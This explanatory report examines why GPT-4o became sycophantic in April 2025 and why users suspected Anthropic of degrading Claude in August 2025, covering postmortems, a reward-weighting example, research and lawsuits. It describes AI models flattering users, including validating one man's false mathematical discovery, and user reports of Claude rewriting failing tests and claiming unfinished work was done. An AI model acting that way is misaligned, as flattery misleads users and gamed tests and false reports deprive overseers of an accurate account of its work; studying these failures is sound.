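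Goedecke held a milder version of this view. He thought sycophancy in AI models was largely deliberate, meant to improve rankings and retain users, and compared it to a "dark pattern", a design that tricks people into things they would rather not do, such as keeping a subscription that is hard to cancel. But he also thought dark patterns could be accidental, since someone who can't find a working "unsubscribe" button is harmed either way. He suspected that people were angry because this version of GPT-4o flattered them too clumsily. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, agreed. He wrote that GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant" in a post reprinted by VentureBeat (2025).

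### The memory feature

Some people suspected ChatGPT's memory feature, which uses details from a person's earlier conversations in later replies. Willison wrote on 2 May that he had been very suspicious of it. The timing gave this suspicion some support, since OpenAI's release notes for the update listed a change to how GPT-4o saved memories.

Memory might lead to flattery directly, if the model uses what it knows about a person to agree with them. The flattery should then be weaker with memory switched off, or for someone with a new account. Such a difference might explain why The Verge's editor got a calmer reply.

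Parakhin proposed that memory had led to the flattery indirectly. When his team was first building a memory feature, it planned to let users see the profiles that the AI wrote about them, but people were outraged by notes such as "has narcissistic tendencies". The team hid the profiles, and "hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF", he wrote. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's preferences among its answers. He said that switching memory off would make no difference, because the flattery was by then in the model's weights.

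Goedecke called Parakhin's story about the profiles "a shockingly upfront disclosure from an AI insider", and The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* presented it as the history of ChatGPT. But Willison (2025), who also quoted it, said it was about Bing. Parakhin was describing his experience at another company, though he may have been right that OpenAI faced the same problem.

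The o3 model provides a rough check on whether access to memories directly causes flattery. According to Goedecke, o3 could use the same memories as GPT-4o, but when he asked it for honest criticism of his personality, it criticized him for being demanding about rephrasing and for changing the subject abruptly. A model can evidently have access to a user's history without fawning, although o3 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, including its training.

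In its 2 May account, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers at MIT and Penn State later found that personalization features often made models more agreeable over long conversations (MIT, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). So people were right to think that memory can encourage flattery, but there is little evidence that it caused the jump in April.

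### "Short-term feedback"

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April. The company said it had tried to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective" but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, it said, GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, refine its training and system prompts, let more people test updates before release, and offer a choice of personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

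OpenAI did not define "short-term feedback." Elsewhere in the post, it said it generally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, and The Decoder and VentureBeat both assumed it meant these. That was a fair reading, but the phrase could equally have covered the A/B tests that Piper suspected or ChatGPT usage figures. OpenAI also did not say whether it had collected a new kind of feedback or given more weight to an old one, or why nobody had caught the problem before release.

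Willison called the post "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything about a fault in a chatbot's personality. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), calling the explanation "paper thin" and complaining that it added little to what people already knew. In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's forum, one user dismissed the talk of an intuitive personality and wrote that the "more likely explanation is strategic", with OpenAI flattering people so that they would stay longer and eventually pay. Another user asked for a simple change log.

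Within hours of the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, answered questions on Reddit. According to VentureBeat, she denied that the flattery was intentional and attributed it to giving too much weight to short-term signals such as thumbs-up ratings. She also said system prompts were too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully. Her explanation suggested that training was the cause, whereas McLaughlin had pointed to the prompt two days earlier. On 30 April, Willison noted that OpenAI had not confirmed whether removing the line about the user's "vibe" was part of the fix, but wrote that "in the absence of a denial" he had decided to believe it was.

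## The reward change OpenAI disclosed in May 2025

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published a fuller postmortem, which traced the flattery to training. The April update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this signal and several other changes had together weakened an older signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

### Changes that looked good one at a time

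To update GPT-4o, OpenAI tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, combines them in a single model and then evaluates that model for launch. Candidates for the April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy" once combined with the others.

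OpenAI cited the user ratings as an example in its postmortem. Ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable replies, so OpenAI thought the new signal based on these ratings had "likely" amplified the shift.

OpenAI did not disclose what its primary reward signal measured, how much weight the new signal had, or how the changes to memory and data had reduced the primary signal's influence. It also did not mention retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away, which would have been the most direct test of its explanation.

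OpenAI's second post was also somewhat at odds with its first. On 29 April, the company said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, but three days later it described a reward signal based on them as an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as to choose examples for fine-tuning. Willison noted that the company had been collecting them for a couple of years by then.

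*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gave a simpler explanation that November. It reported that teams had examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's own text attributes the problem to several changes and is much less certain. The newspaper's version may reflect further work inside the company, or it may just be a shorter statement of the same explanation.

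### How an added signal dilutes an old one

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone setting out to reward flattery. A writer asks ChatGPT about her draft, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback. The flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, 1 − *w*, the totals are:

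- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering reply wins when 0.5 + 0.4*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.4*w*, which means when *w* is greater than 0.375.

| Weight on feedback (*w*) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
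| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Between 0.35 and 0.40, the ranking of the two replies reverses, and training starts to reinforce the opposite habit. In real training the change would be more gradual, because the gap between candor and flattery varies by prompt.

The flattering reply can win even if the engineers leave the primary signal at full strength. If they add the feedback score multiplied by a number *k*, the candid reply totals 0.8 + 0.4*k* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.9*k*, so the flattering reply scores higher once *k* passes 0.6. At that point feedback makes up 0.6 of a total weight of 1.6, which is 0.375 again. The candid reply still leads by 0.3 on the primary signal, but above this threshold the flattering reply's lead on feedback outweighs it.

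The same arithmetic shows how changes can pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose three teams each add a signal with a *k* of 0.25, and on each of the three the flattering reply is ahead by 0.5. Each addition then takes 0.125 off the candid reply's lead of 0.3. With any one of them the candid reply still wins, by 0.175. With two it wins by 0.05, and with all three it loses by 0.075. A team that tested only its own change would have seen nothing wrong. (This treats all three changes as reward signals. OpenAI said that only of the user feedback.)

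The example leaves out a better reply, a warm but honest one that might score 0.8 on both signals. Its total would be 0.8 whatever the weights, and the flattering reply would beat it only if *w* were above 0.75. So a signal based on user feedback does not have to produce flattery. The result depends largely on how often the model generates the warm, honest answer during training, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model generates.

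### How the update passed review

OpenAI's fixed tests of the new model, which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, "generally looked good", but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The company's researchers were already studying related problems, such as models mirroring users and users relying on them emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

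OpenAI was still developing an evaluation for sycophancy when it shipped the update. This was surprising because the Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The A/B tests were favorable too. OpenAI looked at how a small number of users rated replies, chose between replies shown side by side, and used the product. It later conceded that the tests "didn't have the right signals" to reveal sycophancy. The tests had another weakness that the postmortem did not point out. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, so good ratings showed that the training had worked but were poor evidence that the replies were good. If users overrate flattery, that mistake affects both the training and the test.

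The remaining check was by people who talked to the model and judged how it felt, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". According to the postmortem, some of these testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged", and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries described a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This may be compatible with the postmortem, if OpenAI meant only that sycophancy was not on the testers' list of things to check. But the postmortem gives the impression that a few experts felt a vague unease, while the later account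 describes a team that had identified the problem and was discussing it by name before the launch.

OpenAI wrote that it then had to choose between the testers' "subjective flags" and the good results from evaluations and users, and that launching was "the wrong call". It promised that behavior problems, including problems with personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and list known limitations when it announced an update.

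### The prompt and the memory feature

The postmortem was strong evidence against the system prompt as the main cause. It mentioned the prompt only in describing OpenAI's response, which included an edit on Sunday night to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". The edit evidently helped, but that doesn't show that the old prompt had caused the behavior.

Outsiders had little evidence with which to explain the change in the model's behavior. OpenAI's release notes mentioned memory but not the new reward signal, and the company admitted that the notes "didn't have enough information".

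OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy, but later research gives some support to the people who suspected it did. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study led by researchers at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to lead a model to agree with a particular invented person. The models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when that person's profile came directly before the message. An earlier conversation also raised the rate, even when it came from a different invented person. A long analytical text with nothing personal in it lowered the rate slightly.

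ChatGPT kept using its saved memories of users after OpenAI withdrew the update, so if memory alone had caused April's jump in sycophancy, restoring the old model would not have helped.

### User approval as a cause

Goedecke, who had blamed training on users' ratings, and Piper, who had guessed that flattery was winning A/B tests, came closest to OpenAI's explanation. Neither had suggested dilution, in which an older signal loses influence as staff add others.

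User approval helped shape the model's replies during training, and afterwards it also helped OpenAI choose which model to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and then tested those on users. If users like flattery, choosing the model they like best will tend to favor a flattering one, even if none of the models was trained on ratings.

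Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how much people like replies that agree with or validate the user. They examined three public datasets in which people had compared AI replies and chosen the one they preferred. They used another model to grade how far each reply agreed with or validated the user, and its grades matched people's labels about 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
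|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In Chatbot Arena, when two replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Much of this modest preference was reasonable, because it was often largest when the user was right. The researchers concluded that their results weakened the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from human preferences.

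The exceptions matter for ChatGPT, though. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Arena voters are ordinary users who vote for whatever they like, so of the three groups they most resemble people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT. The researchers also pointed out that even sound votes could make a model too agreeable. If most of the claims in a dataset are true, people will rightly reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree with false claims too.

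In a second experiment, the Meta team trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with reinforcement learning. Another AI model scored its replies, using grading instructions that emphasized a quality such as empathy, supportiveness or social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, models trained this way agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose grading instructions played down the same quality. The team had searched for qualities likely to have this effect, and qualities picked at random sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it. Of the team's experiments, this one is closest to OpenAI's account, because a well-meant reward increased flattery that it did not target. But the effect was modest, and the rewards came from an AI grader, not from users.

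Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a study by Ibrahim and others, which found that training language models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Earlier work had put more of the blame on human preferences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that AI assistants often wrongly admitted to mistakes when a user questioned them and repeated errors the user had made. In data on people's preferences, it also found that whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people chose it. This is compatible with the weaker averages of 2026, since no single feature of a reply predicts people's choices very well. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback "does not train away sycophancy", in a passage quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article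 about the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could therefore have known, in general terms, that training on approval was risky.

None of these experiments used thumbs-up data from a chat product. Thumbs ratings differ from votes between two replies because the user rates one reply on its own, and most users never leave a rating. Outsiders also can't repeat OpenAI's training because they don't have its ratings or reward weights.

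Still, the experiments make OpenAI's hedged account more believable than the claim that thumbs-up ratings alone caused the change. In the invented example, the flattering reply scored 0.5 higher on user feedback. If it scored only 0.1 higher, feedback would need three-quarters of the total weight before the flattering reply won. With a bias that weak, something else probably has to go wrong too, such as several simultaneous changes reducing the primary signal's influence.

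### Daily return and the theory of engagement

Romero and others had argued that OpenAI wanted a flattering model because people would use it more. In its May postmortem, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures but did not give the results.

Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one of the tested versions, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the share of people who returned each day or week was an important measure at OpenAI. The company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, recalled that this was "controversial at the time", because colleagues used to judging research demonstrations didn't see why usage mattered.

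Turley was overseeing the April update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not say who made the final decision to release HH. They wrote that "performance metrics won out over vibes". In its postmortem, OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model".

The engagement theory was therefore partly right. OpenAI measured whether people came back, and it released a version that did well on that measure after its own specialists had objected to the flattery. But this doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the model to flatter people. People also return to a product because it has become more useful, which is how OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong explained the company's interest in the measure, and engineers had been trying to improve the model's science and coding in the same update. An A/B test that compares two whole models can't show whether people returned for the flattery or the usefulness.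 Adler, the former safety researcher, described a failure of control rather than a plan when he told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted for it.

The company's later conduct doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI withdrew HH within days although people were returning to it more, which a company interested only in engagement would have been slower to do. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it went back only as far as GG, a version from late March, which was also sycophantic. GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose. (*The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives the restored version as one from November 2024. The investigation is the better source here, since its reporters interviewed people who had worked on the update.)

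The postmortem also doesn't explain the flattery that GG already had, because the reward signal from thumbs-up data was new in the April update. That signal can account only for the jump from GG to HH. OpenAI told users they were back on a version with "more balanced" behavior, but it published no comparable explanation of what had gone wrong in March.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, although Romero had predicted that the company would bring the flattery back in a subtler form. Some users found the new model cold. In October, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, and users can now choose its personality.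 The commercial pressure Romero described was real, but he had expected hidden flattery rather than personalities that users choose.

People continued to disagree about the cause of sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions and found that some regarded it as a byproduct of training on human feedback, while many thought it was a deliberate business decision.

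### What the lawsuits add

Several lawsuits make the stronger claim that OpenAI designed its models to flatter. One is *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), which the advocacy group Tech Justice Law Project filed with another law center. Brooks, an Ontario businessman, asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025. Over the next three weeks he came to believe he had discovered mathematics that could break encryption. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT assured him the discovery was real. His lawyers allege that OpenAI made the product sycophantic on purpose and that the "purported rollback" did not protect him.

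The dates support the second allegation better than the first. Brooks's conversations took place after OpenAI withdrew the April update and made GG the default again. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, cites an analysis by Adler in which ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Extreme flattery therefore remained possible after the rollback, though one man's conversation can't show how the model treated most people.

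The complaints are weaker as evidence of intent. Florida calls sycophancy a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", and supports this with a Washington Post finding that ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. That ratio doesn't show that anyone intended this, and it would also be high for an honest assistant whose users were mostly right. For that reason, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded each claim before counting agreement as a fault.

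Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by a mother whose daughter died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing". As evidence, it quotes the company's post of 29 April 2025, in which OpenAI conceded that it "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This concession might help to prove carelessness, but it is evidence against a deliberate plan, since it admits that the company failed to foresee something.

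On 14 October 2026, eight more states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent, much as states had earlier argued against Meta over social media. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so a court could rule against the company without finding that anyone wanted flattery.

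Internal records would be better evidence than either side's public statements. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed documents on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and on its models' sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively". The most useful documents would date from the days before 25 April 2025 and show which return figures the people who approved HH had seen and what the Model Behavior team had told them about the flattery.

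## Complaints about Claude in August 2025 and the theory of deliberate degradation

In August 2025, Anthropic's customers complained about Claude for weeks before the company confirmed a problem, and some came to believe Anthropic was making the model worse on purpose.

### What users reported

Anthropic offered Claude in three sizes: Opus, the largest, then Sonnet and Haiku. A blogger complained in *Make Claude Great Again!* (blog.gujiakai.top, 6 August 2025) that Opus 4 had become worse at helping with a thesis. Given the same notes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote paragraphs that needed only polishing, while Opus mostly produced lists. The blogger acknowledged that the prompt might be to blame. Anthropic later wrote that it had found early reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. This complaint may have been part of that variation, since none of the faults Anthropic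 disclosed affected Opus 4 before 25 August.

By late August the complaints were more specific, and most were about programming. A Reddit user quoted by The Decoder wrote that Claude had "ignored its own plan and messed up the code". In a 9 September thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a subscriber paying $200 a month said Claude now invented database tables and reported work as done when it was less than half finished. Another said that when code failed its tests, Claude rewrote the tests so that they would pass.

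The more useful reports came from people who had given Claude the same kind of task for months. One of them, also on Hacker News, regularly asked it to search the web for a software component. Claude used to give a good answer at least 80% of the time, but now it often skipped the search and made a component up. Another occasionally had coding assistants convert small projects from JavaScript to TypeScript. Claude Code had done this well several times, but in early September it got badly stuck on one project, and OpenAI's Codex finished it. These comparisons are better evidence than a general feeling of decline, but one failed conversion could be bad luck, and the 80% seems to be an estimate from memory.

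Other users noticed no degradation. A programmer who used Claude through Google's cloud service wrote on Hacker News that he had never seen any. Anthropic later explained that its faults had affected some users repeatedly and others not at all, and that the symptoms differed between platforms.

Users also mixed up several problems in their complaints. Many said Claude had become slow or was freezing, which doesn't mean its answers were worse. Others saw it report edits that never appeared in their files. One commenter suspected that the app was at fault in these cases, because Claude responded as if it had made the changes.

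The number of complaints was a poor guide to how common the problem was. Reddit's Claude Code forum had filled with posts from people saying they had switched to Codex. On 8 September Sam Altman, whose company makes Codex, posted that bots had made it impossible to tell whether such posts came from real people, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says Bots Are Making Social Media Feel 'Fake'*.

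### What Anthropic had changed that summer

Claude Code subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so the heaviest users cost Anthropic the most without paying any more. In mid-July, many of them suddenly began hitting their usage limits much sooner. Brandom (2025) reported in *Anthropic tightens usage limits for Claude Code* that the company had not announced a change and that users saw only the message "Claude usage limit reached" and a time when they could resume. The limits already varied with the load on Anthropic's servers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic appears to tighten the usage limits for Claude code*, so subscribers could not easily tell what they were paying for.

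On 28 July Anthropic announced weekly usage limits, to begin on 28 August. Zeff (2025), in *Anthropic unveils new rate limits to curb Claude Code power users*, reported that the company wanted to stop people from running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", sharing accounts or reselling access. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reported that most subscribers to the most expensive plan could expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 a week but only 24 to 40 of Opus 4. The company spoke of "unprecedented demand" in a thread quoted in Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps*.

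There were other changes too. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.1, on 5 August, and on 28 August, the day the weekly limits began, that model returned an unusual number of errors for about three hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.1* (2025). A Hacker News user counted 50 incidents on Anthropic's status page in July and 40 in August. (Someone replied that Anthropic might just be reporting its outages more faithfully than other companies.)

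Suspicion was reasonable because Anthropic was struggling with demand, had apparently cut what subscribers got without telling them, and ran a serving stack that nobody outside the company could see. But a usage limit differs from a secretly worse model, because users know when they hit a limit. Limits also free up computing power, which reduces the need to degrade the model.

### Quantization or a cheaper model

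The most common technical guess was quantization. In the thread of 9 September, one commenter wrote that Anthropic appeared to be "having to quantise the models to keep up with demand". Storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 lets the same chips serve more people. If Anthropic had done this, quality would likely have dropped on the day of the switch and stayed down for everyone whose requests reached the converted servers. Difficult code would probably have suffered more than simple questions, since the faster or 8-bit services in *Token Arena* lost points on mathematics but not on general knowledge.

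The complaints were mostly about code, but the people who complained used Claude for code much of the time. Some users saw no decline, which is evidence against a switch on every server but not against a switch on some servers.

Others thought Anthropic had quietly replaced the models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. A smaller replacement would be cheaper to run, but it should also write differently. One programmer did report in vintagedave's *Ask HN* thread of 17 September that Claude's coding style had been changing, but a new system prompt could have the same effect. A smaller model would also normally be faster, whereas many users complained that Claude had slowed down, which overloaded servers explain better.

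### Worse answers at busy hours

Some people complained of "throttling", a word that can mean fewer requests, slower replies or worse answers. Anthropic openly limited requests, but they accused it of also lowering the quality of answers when its servers were busy. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that Anthropic served a more heavily quantized model at peak times because "giving bad results has higher user retention than 'try again later'".

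If so, quality should fall every working day when Europe and America are both online, and recover overnight. In the September discussion on Hacker News, one customer wrote that his sessions "noticeably drop in quality" around noon Eastern time. Another said Claude Code often became very slow between 4 and 6 p.m. in Britain. Noon in New York is 5 p.m. in London, so they were describing the same busy period. But the second report was about speed, which drops on any crowded service, and the first gave no test results to support its claim about quality.

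A user could have checked this theory by running the same task at noon and at midnight for several weeks and scoring the answers without knowing when each was written, but neither man mentioned doing this.

### Cost cutting and the new limits

*Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* pointed out that the trouble overlapped with the limits of 28 August. It suggested that Anthropic had either rushed out the limits and accidentally broken something, or "intentionally degraded quality to manage load, then lied about it". The blogger was equally angry about both possibilities.

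Complaints began weeks before the weekly limits took effect on 28 August. Anthropic also listed the API among the affected products, though the limits didn't apply to API customers, who pay by the token. Both facts count against the limits as the cause. The best evidence for a connection was that the problems got much worse on 29 August, the day after the limits began. Anthropic later attributed the worsening to a routine change in how it distributed requests among servers.

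The cost motive also depends on how the customer pays. One commenter on Hacker News compared AI models to slot machines, and another agreed that companies had an incentive to make them dumber so that people would "pull the lever more". That incentive exists only if customers pay for each attempt, because Anthropic alone bears the cost of a subscriber's extra attempts.

Degrading the model could still save computing power if it led subscribers to use Claude less. One subscriber reported that his measured usage had fallen to a third of what it had been a few weeks earlier, partly, he thought, because Claude kept freezing. But subscribers who gave up on Claude might also cancel. The user vintagedave, who had started the 17 September thread, called cost cutting "the natural suspicion" but thought it would be very risky for Anthropic because its customers could easily go elsewhere.

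### Rising expectations

Skeptics thought Claude had not changed. One wrote that people are forgiving at first, because a new model does things the old one couldn't, but that after a few months they rely on it at "95% of its capabilities" and run into more of its failures. The study of Chatbot Arena votes found that people do become harder to satisfy. If this theory were right, the perceived decline would be gradual, start at a different time for each user, and disappear when someone repeated an old task.

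Another commenter objected that such a claim is hard to falsify. The claim is difficult to distinguish from one version of the degradation theory, in which companies launch an impressive model and then weaken it as more people sign up. Under either explanation, a user would be delighted at first and disappointed a few months later.

Some people tried to test whether Claude had become worse or users' standards had risen. One gave the same prompts to the older Sonnet 3.7 and found it much better than the Claude 4 models. If only the user's standards had risen, the older model should have disappointed too. But the user knew which model had written each answer and gave no scores.

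Anthropic had already confirmed several faults by the time of this discussion, so the skeptics were wrong to conclude that nothing had happened, although they were right that impressions are unreliable.

### Anthropic's first two notices

Anthropic published its first notice on 29 August. According to the copy in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests from 17:30 UTC on 25 August until 02:00 on 28 August, and users might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling". The company blamed a new version of its inference (serving) stack, which it had since withdrawn for Opus 4.1. It had found the same problem in Opus 4 and was still reversing the change there. Anthropic also said it often made changes to improve efficiency but always intended to keep response quality the same.

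Willison calculated in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that the fault had lasted 56.5 hours. He thought the incident was notable because complaints that models have become worse often turn out to be unfounded.

Anthropic posted a second notice at 00:15 UTC on 9 September, reporting two more bugs. One affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and became worse from 29 August. The other affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. The company said it had fixed both and was still looking into reports about Opus 4.1. It added that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, read this as a direct answer to the accusation that Anthropic was saving money.

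### How users received the denial

Many users were unimpressed. In the Hacker News thread *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), one commenter summed up the notice as "It's a bug, we fixed it!" Another was sure that Anthropic had degraded Claude "100% on purpose" because it was running out of capacity or losing money, and that it had acted only because customers were leaving for Codex. A third replied that most evidence pointed to good profit margins on running models. None of them cited figures for Anthropic.

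The angry blogger also suspected that Anthropic had spoken up only because Altman had publicly shared a screenshot of the complaints. The post may have hastened the announcement, but it can't have prompted the original repairs, which Anthropic dated to 4 and 5 September, before Altman posted.

A more careful objection was that Anthropic had denied only intending to lower quality. A commenter on Hacker News described how the company could save memory without technically contradicting that denial. While a model writes, the servers store intermediate results for the text so far in a KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Anthropic could quantize this cache, which means storing the results at lower precision, and see no loss in its own evaluations. It could then truthfully say that it had never meant to lower quality, even if users got worse answers on tasks the evaluations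 didn't cover. The commenter had no evidence that Anthropic had done this, but was right that an honest denial of intent does not rule it out.

Anthropic's earlier assurances made matters worse. During complaints in August 2024, it had said it had made "no changes to the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline", in a statement that Willison kept on his blog. Now it said it often made changes for efficiency. "I thought Anthropic said they never mess with their models like this?" one user asked. Willison replied that the company had promised not to change a model's weights without changing the version number, which left it free to optimize the software that runs them. The 2024 statement went further by also denying changes to the inference pipeline, but it covered only one model at one time, so it doesn't strictly conflict with the later statement about efficiency changes.

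Other readers accepted that there had been a bug and tried to identify it. One, who had built similar systems, guessed that Anthropic had made a mistake with speculative decoding. In this method, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. A strict check preserves the large model's output probabilities, while a looser one accepts more of the draft and makes the answers more like the small model's. The reader thought the check had been too loose. Someone objected that the standard method doesn't reduce accuracy, and the reader replied that only a looser check saves money. That was wrong, because even a strict check saves time whenever the large model accepts several tokens at once.

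Another reader guessed at a problem with floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic computers use for fractions. This was closer, since a mismatch in numerical precision exposed one of the bugs Anthropic later disclosed. Both readers assumed that an attempt at efficiency might have accidentally made answers worse, which fits the first notice better than deliberate degradation does.

The blogger demanded refunds, a public chart of Claude's coding scores, and a postmortem with exact causes, software versions and the times of the fixes. Some commenters suggested taking Anthropic at its word. One user pointed out that the company had taken a month to acknowledge the Sonnet bug and might have missed others, but did not accuse it of bad intent.

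On 12 September Anthropic reported that the second bug, which it had listed as resolved, had also affected an older model, Opus 3. Ten minutes later it announced that it had found the root causes of the quality problems and taken steps to address each, and promised a technical postmortem for the following week.

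## The three infrastructure bugs Anthropic disclosed in September 2025

Anthropic published the promised postmortem on 17 September 2025 and blamed three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude. It also gave a fuller version of its earlier denial, writing that it never makes its models worse because of "demand, time of day, or server load".

The bugs were hard to tell apart because Claude runs on several platforms and kinds of chip. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own products and API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and it runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic wants equally good answers from all of them, but each kind of chip needs its own optimized code, so a fault can degrade answers on one kind without affecting the others. All three bugs were active at once for about a week at the end of August.

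| Bug | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, later on some platforms |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| Dropped likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

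In early August, Anthropic was preparing to let Sonnet 4 take in up to a million tokens at once and had configured separate servers for such long requests. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, and those users got worse answers.

On 29 August, Anthropic made what it called a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers so that none is overloaded. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour of 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 20 times the original share.

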